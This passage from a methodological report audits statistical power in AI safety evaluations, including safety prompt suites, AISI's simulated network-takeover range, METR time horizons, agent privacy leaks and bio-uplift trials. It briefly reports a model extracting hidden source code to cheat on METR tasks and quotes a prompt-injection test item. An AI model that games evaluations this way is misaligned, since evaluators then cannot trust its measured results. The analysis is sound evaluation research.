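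| RTE | 3,000 | 3.89 | 1.23 | 91.7 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 1.31 | 0.55 | 97.5 |
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 91.0 |

On the three smallest tasks, the average claimed improvement is well below what the test could reliably detect. On WNLI, the most extreme case, the best model got about eight of 147 items wrong, and a new model would have had to correct nearly all of them to reach the minimum detectable effect. MRPC, which asks whether two sentences mean the same thing, has only about 19% power to detect an improvement of 0.63 points if the rate of disagreement between the models stays the same. Reaching 80% power would take about 11,400 items. Card and colleagues suggested that the field either expand MRPC and SST-2 or stop using them to compare models.

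They also estimated the power of the published comparisons. Most of the papers reported no significance test, and using each paper's own improvement as the assumed effect would have produced observed power. Instead, they predicted each improvement with a regression fitted to all the other comparisons, and found that 46% of the comparisons had adequate power. The individual predictions are rough, since the regression explains only about two thirds of the variation in improvements. The 46% is also probably too high, because developers publish the improvements that look good, and those are overestimated when tests are small.

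Machine translation systems were usually scored with BLEU, which measures how closely a system's output matches human translations across a whole test set. To test whether two systems differ, an analyst can swap their translations of randomly chosen sentences, recalculate the difference in BLEU, and repeat this thousands of times to see what chance alone produces. Card and colleagues studied how much each swap changed the difference for four pairs of English–German systems. Typically, a swap either had no effect or changed the difference by an amount that followed a sharply peaked distribution, and they used this pattern to simulate test sets of any size. They found that a typical set of 2,000 sentences has about 75% power to detect a difference of one BLEU point, which is close to the usual target, but would have only about 26% power to detect half a point.

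Studies using human ratings had the lowest power. Card and colleagues extracted 117 comparisons from 41 papers presented at EMNLP 2019, a major conference on language processing. In 69% of them, people had rated 100 items or fewer, and the most common design had three ratings per item. A realistic simulation of such a study has to account for differences in text quality and in how generous raters are. Few papers reported how much their raters varied, so Card and colleagues took these figures from several large datasets with many ratings per text.

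With the variation typical of those datasets, three raters and 100 items were enough only if the true difference was at least a fifth of the scale, or 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Even with low variation, detecting a difference of 0.2 points on that scale required at least 10 ratings for each of 100 items. The datasets were a convenience sample, so the exact thresholds may not apply to other rating tasks. Readers cannot do a better calculation for 34% of the comparisons, because even the number of ratings per item was not reported.

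All three analyses calculate power to detect improvements of the size researchers usually claim. That suits a field that advances in small steps, but a safety evaluator needs power to detect the effect of concern, which may be larger or smaller.

### Eight suites of safety prompts

Kaur carried out a similar audit of eight widely used safety suites. She took only the number of prompts from each suite and assumed the rest. In her main scenario, the old model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts and the new model to 0.5%. She simulated 8,000 comparisons for each suite and counted how often a one-sided test at the 5% level detected the improvement.

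The table gives her results for four of the suites. The last column uses the one-sided sample-size formula for her other main scenario, in which harmful answers start at 8%, again assuming that they fall by half.

| Suite | Prompts | What it measures | Power, 1% to 0.5% | Power, 8% to 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | Refusal of harmless requests | 14.9% | 60% |
| HarmBench | 400 | Harmful answers | 18.7% | 77% |
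| AdvBench | 520 | Harmful answers | 22.6% | 86% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | Multiple-choice knowledge of safety | 59.3% | over 99% |

None of the eight suites reaches 80% power in the 1% scenario, which requires 3,679 prompts per model, but half of them do in the 8% scenario. A developer whose old model had a 1% harm rate would probably fail to confirm a real halving with AdvBench, and a non-significant result would provide almost no evidence about whether the new model was safer. Seven of the eight suites are still large enough to rule out a 1% harm rate for a single model if that model gives no harmful answers.

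Kaur acknowledges two weaknesses in the audit. The harm rates are assumptions. She takes the 8% from a red-teaming study published in 2022 but names no specific study for the 1%, and she calls her choices "defensible rather than authoritative". The suites also measure different things. XSTest consists of harmless requests that a model might wrongly refuse, so it could not detect a halving of harmful answers however large it was. The SafetyBench figure is for a Chinese subset of multiple-choice questions, from which its makers removed items with highly sensitive keywords. Both ends of the range from 14.9% to 59.3% thus come from tests that don't count harmful answers.

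These two suites have much more statistical power for their real purposes than the audit suggests. In a two-sided test, XSTest has about 89% power to detect a fall in wrongful refusals from 20% to 10%. If two models disagree on 10% of the SafetyBench questions, the paired bound gives a minimum detectable effect of 1.9 points.

The results for AdvBench and HarmBench are more useful because both suites consist of harmful requests. They also don't depend on the assumed 1% harm rate, because we can instead calculate the rate at which each suite is large enough. AdvBench has 80% power to detect a halving of the harm rate if the old model gives harmful answers to at least 6.7% of prompts, while HarmBench needs at least 8.6%. A developer can compare these thresholds with its previous model's measured rate.

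Several of Kaur's simplifications affect her power estimates, mostly by raising them. A two-sided test would lower AdvBench's power in the 1% scenario from 22.6% to about 15%. Kaur also treats the prompts as independent, although she notes that many come from shared templates. If the prompts came in families of 10 with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, the design effect would be 1.9, and AdvBench's 520 prompts would be equivalent to 274 independent ones.

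On the other hand, her simulation gives each model its own prompts, while in practice both models would answer the same ones. Pairing often increases power, but there are too few failures here for it to make a difference. Even if every prompt that draws a harmful response from the new model also draws one from the old model, only 2.6 of the 520 responses would change from harmful to safe on average. An exact one-sided test needs at least five such changes for a significant result, which would happen about 12% of the time.

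### Ten attempts at one simulated attack

A developer can easily fix an underpowered prompt test by writing more prompts. Tests of AI agents are harder to enlarge because one trial may be a long attempt at a complicated task. For example, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", in which an agent has to complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours.

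AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts.

One confirmed completion is enough to show that a model can carry out this attack. The first three came in April, and further runs couldn't have overturned that finding. It applies to the test conditions, in which AISI directed the model to attack and gave it network access, and the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

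The model's success rate is much less certain. The exact 95% interval is about 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10 attempts, and about 26% to 88% for 6 in 10. Fisher's exact test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.37. Given the first version's 3 successes, the newer checkpoint would have needed at least 9 for the difference to be significant. The doubling is therefore weak evidence that the newer checkpoint is better at this attack.

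To plan a proper comparison, an evaluator could treat 30% and 60% as the true success rates. The standard formula then gives

n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.24) / 0.3² ≈ 39

or roughly 40 runs per model for 80% power, and a few more if the evaluator uses Fisher's test. With 10 runs each, Fisher's test would detect this difference only about 12% of the time. Even 40 may be optimistic, because the observed doubling could owe something to luck. If the difference that matters is between 30% and 50%, each model needs about 90 runs. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, so 40 runs could use 4 billion tokens for each model.

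AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change estimates of what frontier models can do. Its stronger evidence comes from a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which represents an industrial control system. The first version never completed it, and the newer checkpoint did so in 3 of 10 attempts. This proves that the newer checkpoint can complete the network, but not that the first version couldn't. A model with a 20% chance of success would fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time, and if the first version also had ten attempts, comparing 0 with 3 successes gives a p-value of about 0.21. Ten failures would therefore not have been enough to report in April that the model lacked this ability. AISI made no such claim and noted that the model had become stuck in the ordinary office part of the network before it reached the industrial part.

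The number of steps completed carries more information than success or failure. In April, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, completed 16, with 10 runs each. A t-test would find this six-step difference significant if the standard deviation between runs was below about 6.4 steps. The unit of analysis is still the whole run, because an agent that gets stuck at step 12 usually never reaches the later steps. Treating each model's 320 steps as independent trials would greatly overstate the comparison's precision.

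AISI's chart shows the range from the worst run to the best instead of a confidence interval. The range is a poor guide to uncertainty because it tends to widen as runs are added, while a confidence interval tends to narrow. Some older models had only 5 runs with the full token budget, so they may appear more consistent than the models with 10. If AISI published the number of steps completed in each run, readers could calculate the confidence intervals themselves.

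Even 40 runs per model would only rank the models on this one network. More runs on it can't show whether another network would favour the other model. AISI has only two such networks, so it doesn't use them to estimate how quickly the capability is growing.

### When a suite runs out of long tasks

METR tests new models on a suite of software tasks of very different lengths. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, runs the model on each task six times, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

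In May 2026, METR put the time horizon of an early version of Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in the suite took 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. With so few long tasks, the suite's minimum detectable effect in this range had become very large. METR described measurements there as "unstable and less meaningful", though it thought the suite could still pick out a much more capable model.

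The top of that interval is about 6.5 times the bottom. AISI calculates from METR's data that the length of task models can complete with 80% reliability has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that pace, the interval covers about 11 months of progress. If a developer had decided to add safeguards once a model's horizon reached 40 hours, it couldn't have determined from this measurement whether the model had reached that threshold.

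The leading models are also hard to rank with this suite. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours that contains the whole interval for Mythos Preview. Cotra (2026), a METR researcher, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that it is "really hard to discriminate between different capability levels" at this range. Both models attempted largely the same tasks, so a paired analysis might separate them better than the two intervals suggest, but it would still depend on the few long tasks that only one model can do.

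Running the long tasks more often helps little, because much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. In METR's example, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. For tasks in the first two groups, a seventh run would almost certainly give the same result as the first six.

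Miller's variance formula shows how much this matters. Assume that a model's results on the longest tasks follow the same pattern, and that it succeeds half the time on the mixed third. The variance between tasks is then 1/6 and the average variance between runs of the same task is 1/12. With t tasks and K runs of each, the standard error of the average success rate is

√{[1/6 + 1/(12K)] / t}

| Long tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error (points) |
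|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 22 |
| 5 | 6 | 30 | 19 |
| 5 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 18 |
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 9 |

With five tasks, going from six runs per task to an unlimited number lowers the standard error by less than one point. Spreading the same 30 runs over 30 different tasks would halve the standard error. The exact figures are only illustrative, because the assumed pattern comes from shorter tasks and an older model. But extra runs can't replace tasks whenever a model consistently passes some tasks and consistently fails others.

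In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its task suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take 8 hours or longer from 14 to 31. The upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. GPT-5's estimated horizon also rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and one GPT-4 version's fell by 57%. METR attributes these changes mainly to the new mix of tasks and to random variation between runs. Evaluators who add tasks to gain precision therefore have to re-test older models before comparing them with new ones, as METR did for 14 of its 33 models.

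AISI has the same shortage in its suite of shorter cybersecurity tasks, only six of which would take an expert 8 hours or more. AISI reports that Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a tight token limit. If the six were a random sample of similar tasks, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the share of such tasks the model fails would be 39%. Repeating the same six tasks would not lower this bound. When a model solves every task in a suite, the results also set no upper limit on its ability, which is why AISI's error bars for the newest models extend so far upwards.

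Repeating runs also doesn't correct errors in the human completion times. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the other 26. If experts tend to overestimate how long such tasks take, every model's horizon in that range will be too long.

Cheating adds another source of error. In June, METR (2026) reported that its measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated the model's attempts to cheat. In one case, the model had extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. Evaluators have to decide whether to score such a run as a success, a failure or no result, and adding runs doesn't settle that question. They can at least state their rule before the test and also report the result under the alternative rules.

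Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next measurements in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It also includes more open-ended work, such as designing a new AI evaluation, which METR's researchers scored. The longer tasks directly address the shortage. An evaluator planning a comparison on the open-ended tasks also has to allow for disagreement between human scorers, as Card and colleagues did for ratings of text.

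## Model evaluations that planned or reported a detectable effect

Evaluators who calculate power before testing can still change the test. Four studies state how large an effect they could detect or would treat as important. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) tested a safety layer for chatbots whose users may harm themselves or others. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) measured how often AI agents with access to a user's calendar, messages and other apps pass on private information to people who shouldn't have it. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) examined whether a model's safety scores change when it runs inside a scaffold. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) plans a study of whether models can tell an instruction they should follow from one that merely appears in a document.

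The detectable effect stated for an evaluation can be based on a safety decision, a statistical convention, or the available sample size. Readers can tell whether the test was large enough for its purpose only when the effect is based on a safety decision.

| Study | Trial unit | Sample size | Stated effect | Source of the effect | When it was set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areias and colleagues | Conversation in which the user shows a risk of harm | At least 197 per model | Cohen's h of 0.20, about 10 points near a 50% rate | Equals a conventional "small" effect | Before the test |
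| Goel and Gurevych | Scenario | 117 per agent | 11.7 points | Calculated from the 117 scenarios | After filtering had fixed the sample |
| Gringras | Benchmark question | Up to 2,617 per model and set-up | 5.8 points within one benchmark; ±2 points for equivalence | 5.8 follows from 500 questions; ±2 is a judgement about what is negligible | The ±2 margin before data collection |
| Reynolds | Set of four related prompts | 12 sets in the next pilot | 20 points | A judgement about what is worth acting on | Before data collection, which has not begun |

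All four are research papers rather than release reviews, and none comes from a leading AI developer or a government institute. The figures of ±2 and 20 points are the closest they come to a threshold taken from a safety decision. The papers were chosen because they discuss detectable effects, so they can't show how common such planning is.

### A conventional effect size

Areias and colleagues tested a safety layer in which a small classifier reads the conversation so far and flags possible risk, and a second model checks the flag. If the second model confirms the risk, the system adds instructions to the chatbot's prompt on how to respond properly. The researchers had a simulated patient talk to GPT-5-chat and Qwen3.5-27B, with and without the layer. Five licensed psychologists then judged the responses without knowing which version they were reading.

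The main outcome was the share of risky conversations in which the chatbot responded properly, for instance by asking about the danger and offering suitable crisis resources. Areias and colleagues had no earlier data on this rate, so they planned around Cohen's h, a measure of the difference between two proportions:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

The statistician Jacob Cohen suggested calling an effect size of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Areias and colleagues chose 0.20 and called it the minimum clinically meaningful effect, but gave no clinical reason for the number.

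An h of 0.20 can mean a rise from 50% to 60%, from 90% to 95%, or from 1% to 4%. If the outcome were the share of suicidal users whom the chatbot ignored, a rise from 1% to 4% would be a disaster, even though an h of 0.20 is conventionally considered small. A planner who starts from h therefore has to convert it into percentage points at the expected rate and judge whether that change would matter.

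Choosing the sample size based on the decision the results would inform could have led to a different number. For example, a clinic that would use the chatbot only if it ignored fewer than 1% of users at risk would need at least 299 conversations without a failure, rather than 197.

Areias and colleagues say they used McNemar's test to calculate the 197 pairs per model, but 197 matches a simpler formula, (1.96 + 0.84)² / h², which compares one measured rate with a fixed, known one. If the responses with and without the layer were unrelated, the study would need about 390 pairs per model. 197 pairs is correct only if the paired responses have a correlation of about 0.5.

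The final dataset contained 499 conversations with risk, spread over two models and two conditions. Split evenly, each model would have about 250 conversations, which exceeds 197, but only about 125 pairs, and the sample size for McNemar's test is the number of pairs.

The shortfall mattered little because the effects were large. The estimated rate of proper responses rose from 28.3% to 87.5% for Qwen3.5-27B and from 62.9% to 88.5% for GPT-5-chat. Nine of the ten researchers work for Sword Health, the study's sponsor, so it matters that the psychologists were blinded.

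The GPT-5-chat result is less precise than the plan implied. Its 95% credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval, runs from a gain of 7.2 points to one of 50. The lower end is below the roughly 9 points that h = 0.20 represents at that starting rate, so the data don't quite rule out an effect smaller than the planned minimum. Much of the width probably comes from differences between the five psychologists, which the final analysis included but the sample-size formula did not. Adding psychologists would therefore narrow the interval much more than adding conversations.

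### An effect calculated from the available sample

Goel and Gurevych tested 15 agents on ordinary requests, such as sending a colleague a status update from a to-do list that also contains medical appointments. An agent failed a scenario if its message included any item the recipient shouldn't see. Twelve agents failed more than half of the scenarios. The average failure rate was 67.9%, on scenarios selected because they had led other models to leak.

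The sample of 117 was the number of scenarios left after filtering. A search program generated scenarios and kept 480 that often led the other models to leak. The researchers reduced these to 140 while checking that the scenarios made sense and balancing the types of failure, then removed 23 duplicates. Using a power formula, they calculated that 117 scenarios gave a minimum detectable effect of 11.7 points at 80% power and 14.8 points at 95%.

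This calculation describes the sample left after filtering rather than planning its size. The researchers could have reported a minimum detectable effect of about 16 points if filtering had left 60 scenarios, or about 7.5 points if it had left 300. No number of scenarios could have been too small, because nobody had said how small a difference the study needed to detect.

Goel and Gurevych add that the effects they emphasise are "larger than the minimum detectable differences implied by these sample sizes". This offers little reassurance, because researchers choose which effects to emphasise after seeing the results, and large effects attract attention.

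A sample-size plan would start from the decision the reader has to make. Suppose a company would switch agents if another agent's leak rate across scenarios were 5 percentage points lower. If the two agents disagreed on 20% of scenarios, the company would need about 630 scenarios under the paired bound of Zhuang and colleagues. Goel and Gurevych built a generator that can produce more scenarios, so they were not limited to 117.

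The detectable difference of 11.7 points also depends on the formula. Goel and Gurevych describe a test of two proportions, but their number matches the formula for comparing one proportion with a known value, as in the mental-health study. With two separate groups of 117, the detectable difference would be about 16 points. A paired calculation is more suitable because all the agents faced the same scenarios. It gives 11.7 points if two agents' results differ on about a fifth of the scenarios.

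None of these versions accounts for clustering, although the 117 scenarios are variations on 28 templates. If results within a template were as strongly correlated as those for the translated maths problems in MGSM (0.28), the effective sample size would be about 62.

A minimum detectable effect can prevent overclaiming even when it is only descriptive, and Goel and Gurevych sometimes use theirs this way. One type of failure has only 18 scenarios and a minimum detectable effect of 26.1 points by their formula, so they treat comparisons between failure types as descriptive. They also find no significant difference between two ways of showing agents the screen, with 12 to 22 usable runs in each group, and write that this doesn't establish equivalence.

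They are less careful with observed power, which they report as 99.7% or higher for four of their main findings. Observed power gives no information beyond the p-value, and two of these figures were also calculated from unsuitable inputs. Both figures are for a second experiment, in which two agents had to operate the apps themselves instead of reading the apps' contents as text.

Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 14% of its attempts in the text version and 43% in the second experiment. The reported power of 99.7% corresponds to a sample of 50, the number of scenarios the agent started. But only 14 runs were usable, because most reached the step limit first, and the 43% is 6 leaks in those 14. With 14 runs, a test would have about a 60% chance of detecting a rise from 14% to 43%.

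For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the power table compares 46% with 80% and reports 99.9% power. The 46% is a share of all scenarios, including those the agent refused, while the 80% is a share of usable runs only. The like-for-like comparison is 54 leaks in 99 attempts against 8 in 10, which isn't a significant difference (Fisher's exact test, p of about 0.18). Goel and Gurevych warn elsewhere that these samples are too small for a precise estimate.

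### Effects chosen because they would matter

Gringras registered an equivalence margin of ±2 percentage points before collecting data. He then tested six models on four safety benchmarks, first directly and then inside each of three scaffolds, collecting 60,112 scored answers.

The map-reduce scaffold splits a question into parts and sends each to a separate model call. It lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 points, with a 95% interval from 6.4 to 8.1. Much of this drop may be an artefact, because splitting a multiple-choice question often removed the answer options. The other two scaffolds, one that lets the model use simple tools and one that adds a critic, each lowered the share by 0.8 points. Both effects were statistically significant and within Gringras's margin, so they are probably real but small by that standard.

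That conclusion depends on the margin. The 90% interval for the fall is 0.30 to 1.19 points for the first of these scaffolds and 0.28 to 1.37 points for the second. Both scaffolds would pass with a margin of 1.5 points and fail with a margin of 1 point. A fall of 2 points means one more unsafe answer in every 50, which might be acceptable if the answer is mildly biased but not if it helps with a weapon. A release decision based on this result would need a margin suited to the harm.

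The equivalence result also applies to an average over six models, whereas a developer releases one model. With the critic, GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large 2 each lost 3.9 points and Llama 4 gained 3.8, changes that largely cancelled out in the average. Showing equivalence within 2 points with 80% power would take about 8,000 answers per set-up if answers were independent and 75% of them were safe. The whole study had about 15,000 answers, but each model had at most 2,617. That number would be enough for a single model only if the two set-ups disagreed on no more than about 12% of questions.

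Gringras also states a detectable effect based on the sample size. With 500 questions and a starting rate of 90% safe answers, each comparison within one benchmark has 80% power to detect a fall of about 5.8 percentage points. The starting rate was only 33.8% on the benchmark for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. Chance variation is larger at that rate, so the same formula gives a minimum detectable fall of about 8 points. Gringras notes that his calculation ignores the gain in precision from asking the same questions in every set-up, so the true figures may be lower.

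Reynolds starts from an effect worth acting on and revises how to use it. His test prompts contrast cases where a model should obey a command, such as a user writing "Ignore the previous sentence and output BLUE", with cases where it should not, such as a similar command in a webpage the user wants summarized. The planned study will measure how much a model's behaviour changes when the authority behind an instruction changes, beyond the change caused by irrelevant rewording.

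Reynolds's first plan had a pass/fail gate that required at least three of the four prompt sets in each category to show an effect whose 95% interval lay entirely above 20 points. He dropped the gate before collecting any data for the study, because effect estimates that pass it will be exaggerated on average.

If the true effect is 30 points and the standard error is 10, the 95% confidence interval lies entirely above 20 points only when the estimate exceeds 39.6, which happens about 17% of the time. The estimates that meet this requirement average about 45 points, or 1.5 times the true effect. If the interval only had to lie above zero, 85% of estimates would meet the requirement, and they would average about 33 points.

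Reynolds also found a fault in the correction for irrelevant rewording. The old rule subtracted the largest of several measured shifts, which noise tends to make too high even when rewording has no effect. The new rule subtracts the average shift.

He keeps 20 points as the smallest effect worth acting on and will use it to decide how many prompt sets and repetitions the study needs. He will report one pooled estimate with its uncertainty and base any decision on the stated consequences of error. This is close to the planning described at the start of the report, although the paper doesn't explain why the threshold is 20 points instead of 10 or 30.

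He objects to the size of the effects that pass the gate, not to the decision itself. A regulator might reasonably demand strong evidence that an effect exceeds 20 points, and such a gate wrongly passes an effect of exactly 20 points only 2.5% of the time. The regulator could keep the gate and have the evaluator publish every estimate, including those that failed. However, an 80% chance of passing when the true effect is 30 points requires about four times as much data as an 80% chance of distinguishing a 20-point effect from zero.

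Reynolds's pilot supports Sim's warning against taking an effect size from a pilot. It used 18 prompts and three models, and three AI judges scored the 54 answers with and without seeing the expected behaviour. For one judge, hiding the expected behaviour lowered agreement with Reynolds's own labels on policy compliance by 16.7 points. When Reynolds analysed the three judges together, the estimate for that judge fell to 9.7 points, and the average across judges was 5.2 points, with an interval from −8.5 to 21.6. A study planned around the 16.7-point estimate would collect about a tenth of the data needed to detect an effect of 5.2 points.

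### When the study departs from its plan

Pre-registration lets readers see where a study departed from its plan, as Gringras's second phase did. He registered a separate protocol for testing how the intensity of scaffolding affects the answers. It called for questions that were not in the main study. The experiment produced 14,400 records from 600 questions, but all 600 were also in the main study. Gringras also did not run the registered statistical tests, and he counted records that the protocol would have excluded. He reports these departures himself and calls the results "purely descriptive".

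The second phase is therefore best treated as exploratory, however many records it has. Because it reuses the same 600 questions, any peculiarity in them could appear in both phases, so agreement between the phases is weaker confirmation than it would be with new questions.

The main study also changed after registration. Gringras had registered 500 questions as a test of sycophancy, then realised that they tested factual knowledge about AI systems, such as whether a model uses a particular mechanism. He added a sycophancy benchmark in an addendum to the registration and kept the original questions as a control. A power calculation would not have revealed this mistake, because 500 questions give the same precision whatever they measure.

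A later experiment compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions. Gringras fixed its design before collecting the data but labels it exploratory because the idea came from the main results. On factual questions about AI, the two versions differed by only 1 point, and he correctly declines to call them equivalent. Each version received 100 answers, but these came from just 10 questions, each answered by five models in two set-ups, so they are weak evidence about other factual questions.

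A sample planned for one outcome may also be too small to detect effects on others. Areias and colleagues planned their sample to detect an improvement in proper responses, but they also checked whether the safety layer made chatbots overreact, for example by recommending emergency help when a milder response was more suitable. For Qwen3.5-27B, the estimated rate of overreaction rose from 6.5% to 8.1%. Starting from 6.5%, the planned effect of h = 0.20 would be a rise to about 12%, so the study was not designed to detect an increase much smaller than a doubling.

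Their claim that risk detection did not get worse in longer conversations has the same problem. They divided the conversations into three groups by length and found no significant differences, but did not say how large a decline this comparison could have detected. Detection in long conversations matters because danger often emerges gradually. To support the claim, they would need to state the largest acceptable decline in advance and include enough long conversations to rule it out.

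## Trials of AI assistance and persuasion with human participants

Testing a model on its own can't answer some safety questions. Whether a model helps a novice with a dangerous task depends on what the novice asks, understands and manages to do with the answer. Researchers measure this help, called uplift, by giving one group an AI model and ordinary tools such as a search engine, giving a second group only the tools, and comparing the results. Each unit in the sample is a person, or a team if people work together, so a larger sample means recruiting and paying more people, sometimes for weeks.

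### Planning for the smallest uplift of concern

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose rules for planning such trials. They measure uplift as a ratio:

U = performance with AI / performance without AI

An uplift ratio (U) of 1 means no gain, and a ratio of 5 means people do five times as well with the model as without it. Researchers should choose a sample large enough to detect the smallest uplift of safety concern, for example U ≥ 5, with at least 95% power at the 5% significance level. If the result is not significant, they should run an equivalence test against bounds fixed in advance before anyone claims the model is safe. Vaccaro and colleagues also want pre-registration and lenient corrections for multiple testing, because strict corrections can hide a real risk.

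They reason that missing a model that pushes a malicious user past a catastrophic threshold is worse than a false alarm, and conclude that uplift trials should invert the usual priorities of behavioural science. But their own standard of 95% power and a 5% significance level sets both error rates at 5%, which suits a planner who considers the two errors equally bad.

A planner who considers a missed danger worse than a false alarm can also raise the significance level. A one-sided test at the 20% level with 95% power requires about as many participants as one at the 5% level with 80% power. By contrast, raising power from 80% to 95% at the two-sided 5% level requires about 66% more participants.

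The choice of fivefold is harder to defend. Vaccaro and colleagues offer it as an example without justifying it, and the highest ratio in their review of earlier trials is 2.5. A trial planned to detect only fivefold uplift may miss threefold uplift. That risk is hard to justify when the trial measures help with a biological weapon, because if many people make an attempt, tripling the success rate triples the expected number of successes.

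A ratio also means little without the baseline. If 25% of people succeed without AI, a fivefold increase is impossible. A fivefold increase from 0.1% adds 4 successes per 1,000 attempts, while a 1.5-fold increase from 20% adds 100. Planners should therefore state the expected success rate in both groups.

When nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that the model has created a new capability. In a small trial, an infinite ratio can easily occur by chance. Suppose 6.6% of people succeed whether or not they have AI. With eight people per group, there is a 24% chance that at least one person succeeds with AI and nobody does without it. With 76 per group, the chance is below 1%.

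### The 2024 trials and the dispute over "not significant"

The early trials fell far short of this standard. In the RAND study *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), teams played attackers and planned a biological attack, some with an AI model and the internet and others with only the internet. Experts scored how viable the plans were. Vaccaro and colleagues list 15 teams, with four to six per condition, and an uplift ratio of 0.94, not significantly different from 1.

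With five teams per condition, a t-test has 80% power only if the true difference is at least about two standard deviations. A difference that large would put the average AI-assisted team above about 98% of the unassisted ones. DailyAI quotes Mouton as saying that the models of the time couldn't close the knowledge gap an attacker faces, but that future models might. His caution about future models is sound, but a trial this small couldn't show that the existing ones gave no useful help. The RAND team wanted later tests to involve more researchers and less irrelevant variation.

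OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial with 50 biology experts and 50 students. In each group, 25 people had GPT-4 and the internet, and 25 had only the internet. Participants answered five research questions, and graders scored the answers without knowing which tools each participant had used. Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students. OpenAI reported that neither gain was statistically significant and concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift".

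The main dispute was over OpenAI's use of a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. OpenAI had run a separate test for each measure, task and group. If it corrected for all 50 combinations, each test had to reach a p-value of 0.001. For a comparison of 25 people with 25, that raises the minimum detectable effect from about 0.7 standard deviations to about 1.2. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the gain would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy.

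Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor, argued that OpenAI should not have corrected for multiple comparisons. In his view, the study had one obvious question, whether GPT-4 made people more accurate, and a correction designed for searching through many unrelated hypotheses made a real effect look like chance. He added that 25 people per cell were too few to support any reassurance. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, also reports the correction as the core objection, but thinks even "mild uplift" may overstate the result because participants only looked for information and didn't make anything.

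Marcus is right about the correction, but some of his other evidence is weaker than he suggests. On one task, 4 of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the score that OpenAI treated as concerning, compared with 1 of 25 without it. Marcus points out that this could mean a fourfold increase in the chance of success, but the 95% interval for that ratio runs from about 0.5 to 33, and he picked the task after seeing the results. He also compares the experts' gains on all five tasks to five coin flips landing the same way, a 1-in-32 chance. But the same 50 experts did all five tasks, so a few unusually able people in one group could have raised its scores on every task.

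OpenAI had conceded much of this in its report, writing that the trial could detect only "very large effect sizes" and that standard significance tests guard against false positives, although false negatives may be much more harmful here. It had kept the sample small partly to limit how many people learned dangerous information, and it planned to use the data for power calculations in later trials. It also said that nobody knew how large a gain would be dangerous. Pre-registering total accuracy as the main outcome would have prevented the dispute about the correction, but without a threshold for concern, nobody could say whether a gain of 0.88 points mattered.

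### Small trials in developers' reports

Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed nine public evaluations of how much AI models help people with harmful tasks. Five were by Anthropic, two were by Meta, and the other two were the RAND and OpenAI trials. The table gives the details as the review lists them.

| Trial | Sample | Uplift ratio | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, attack planning | 15 teams, 4–6 per condition | 0.94 | No |
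| OpenAI, research tasks | 100 people, 25 per condition | 1.15 | No |
| Meta, attack planning | Not given | Not given | No |
| Meta, cybersecurity challenge | 62 people, tested with and without AI | Not given | No |
| Anthropic, risk-related questions | 30 people, 10 per condition | Not given | No |
| Anthropic, acquisition task | 24 people, 8 per condition | Not given | No |
| Anthropic, acquisition plans (Claude 3.7 Sonnet card) | Not given | 2.1 | Yes |
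| Anthropic, acquisition plans (Claude 4 card) | Not given | 2.5 (Opus 4), 1.7 (Sonnet 4), 1.5 (Sonnet 3.7) | Only Opus 4 |
| Anthropic, virus task (Claude Opus 4.5 card) | Not given | 1.97 (Opus 4.5), 1.82 (Opus 4), 1.32 (Sonnet 3.7) | Not stated |

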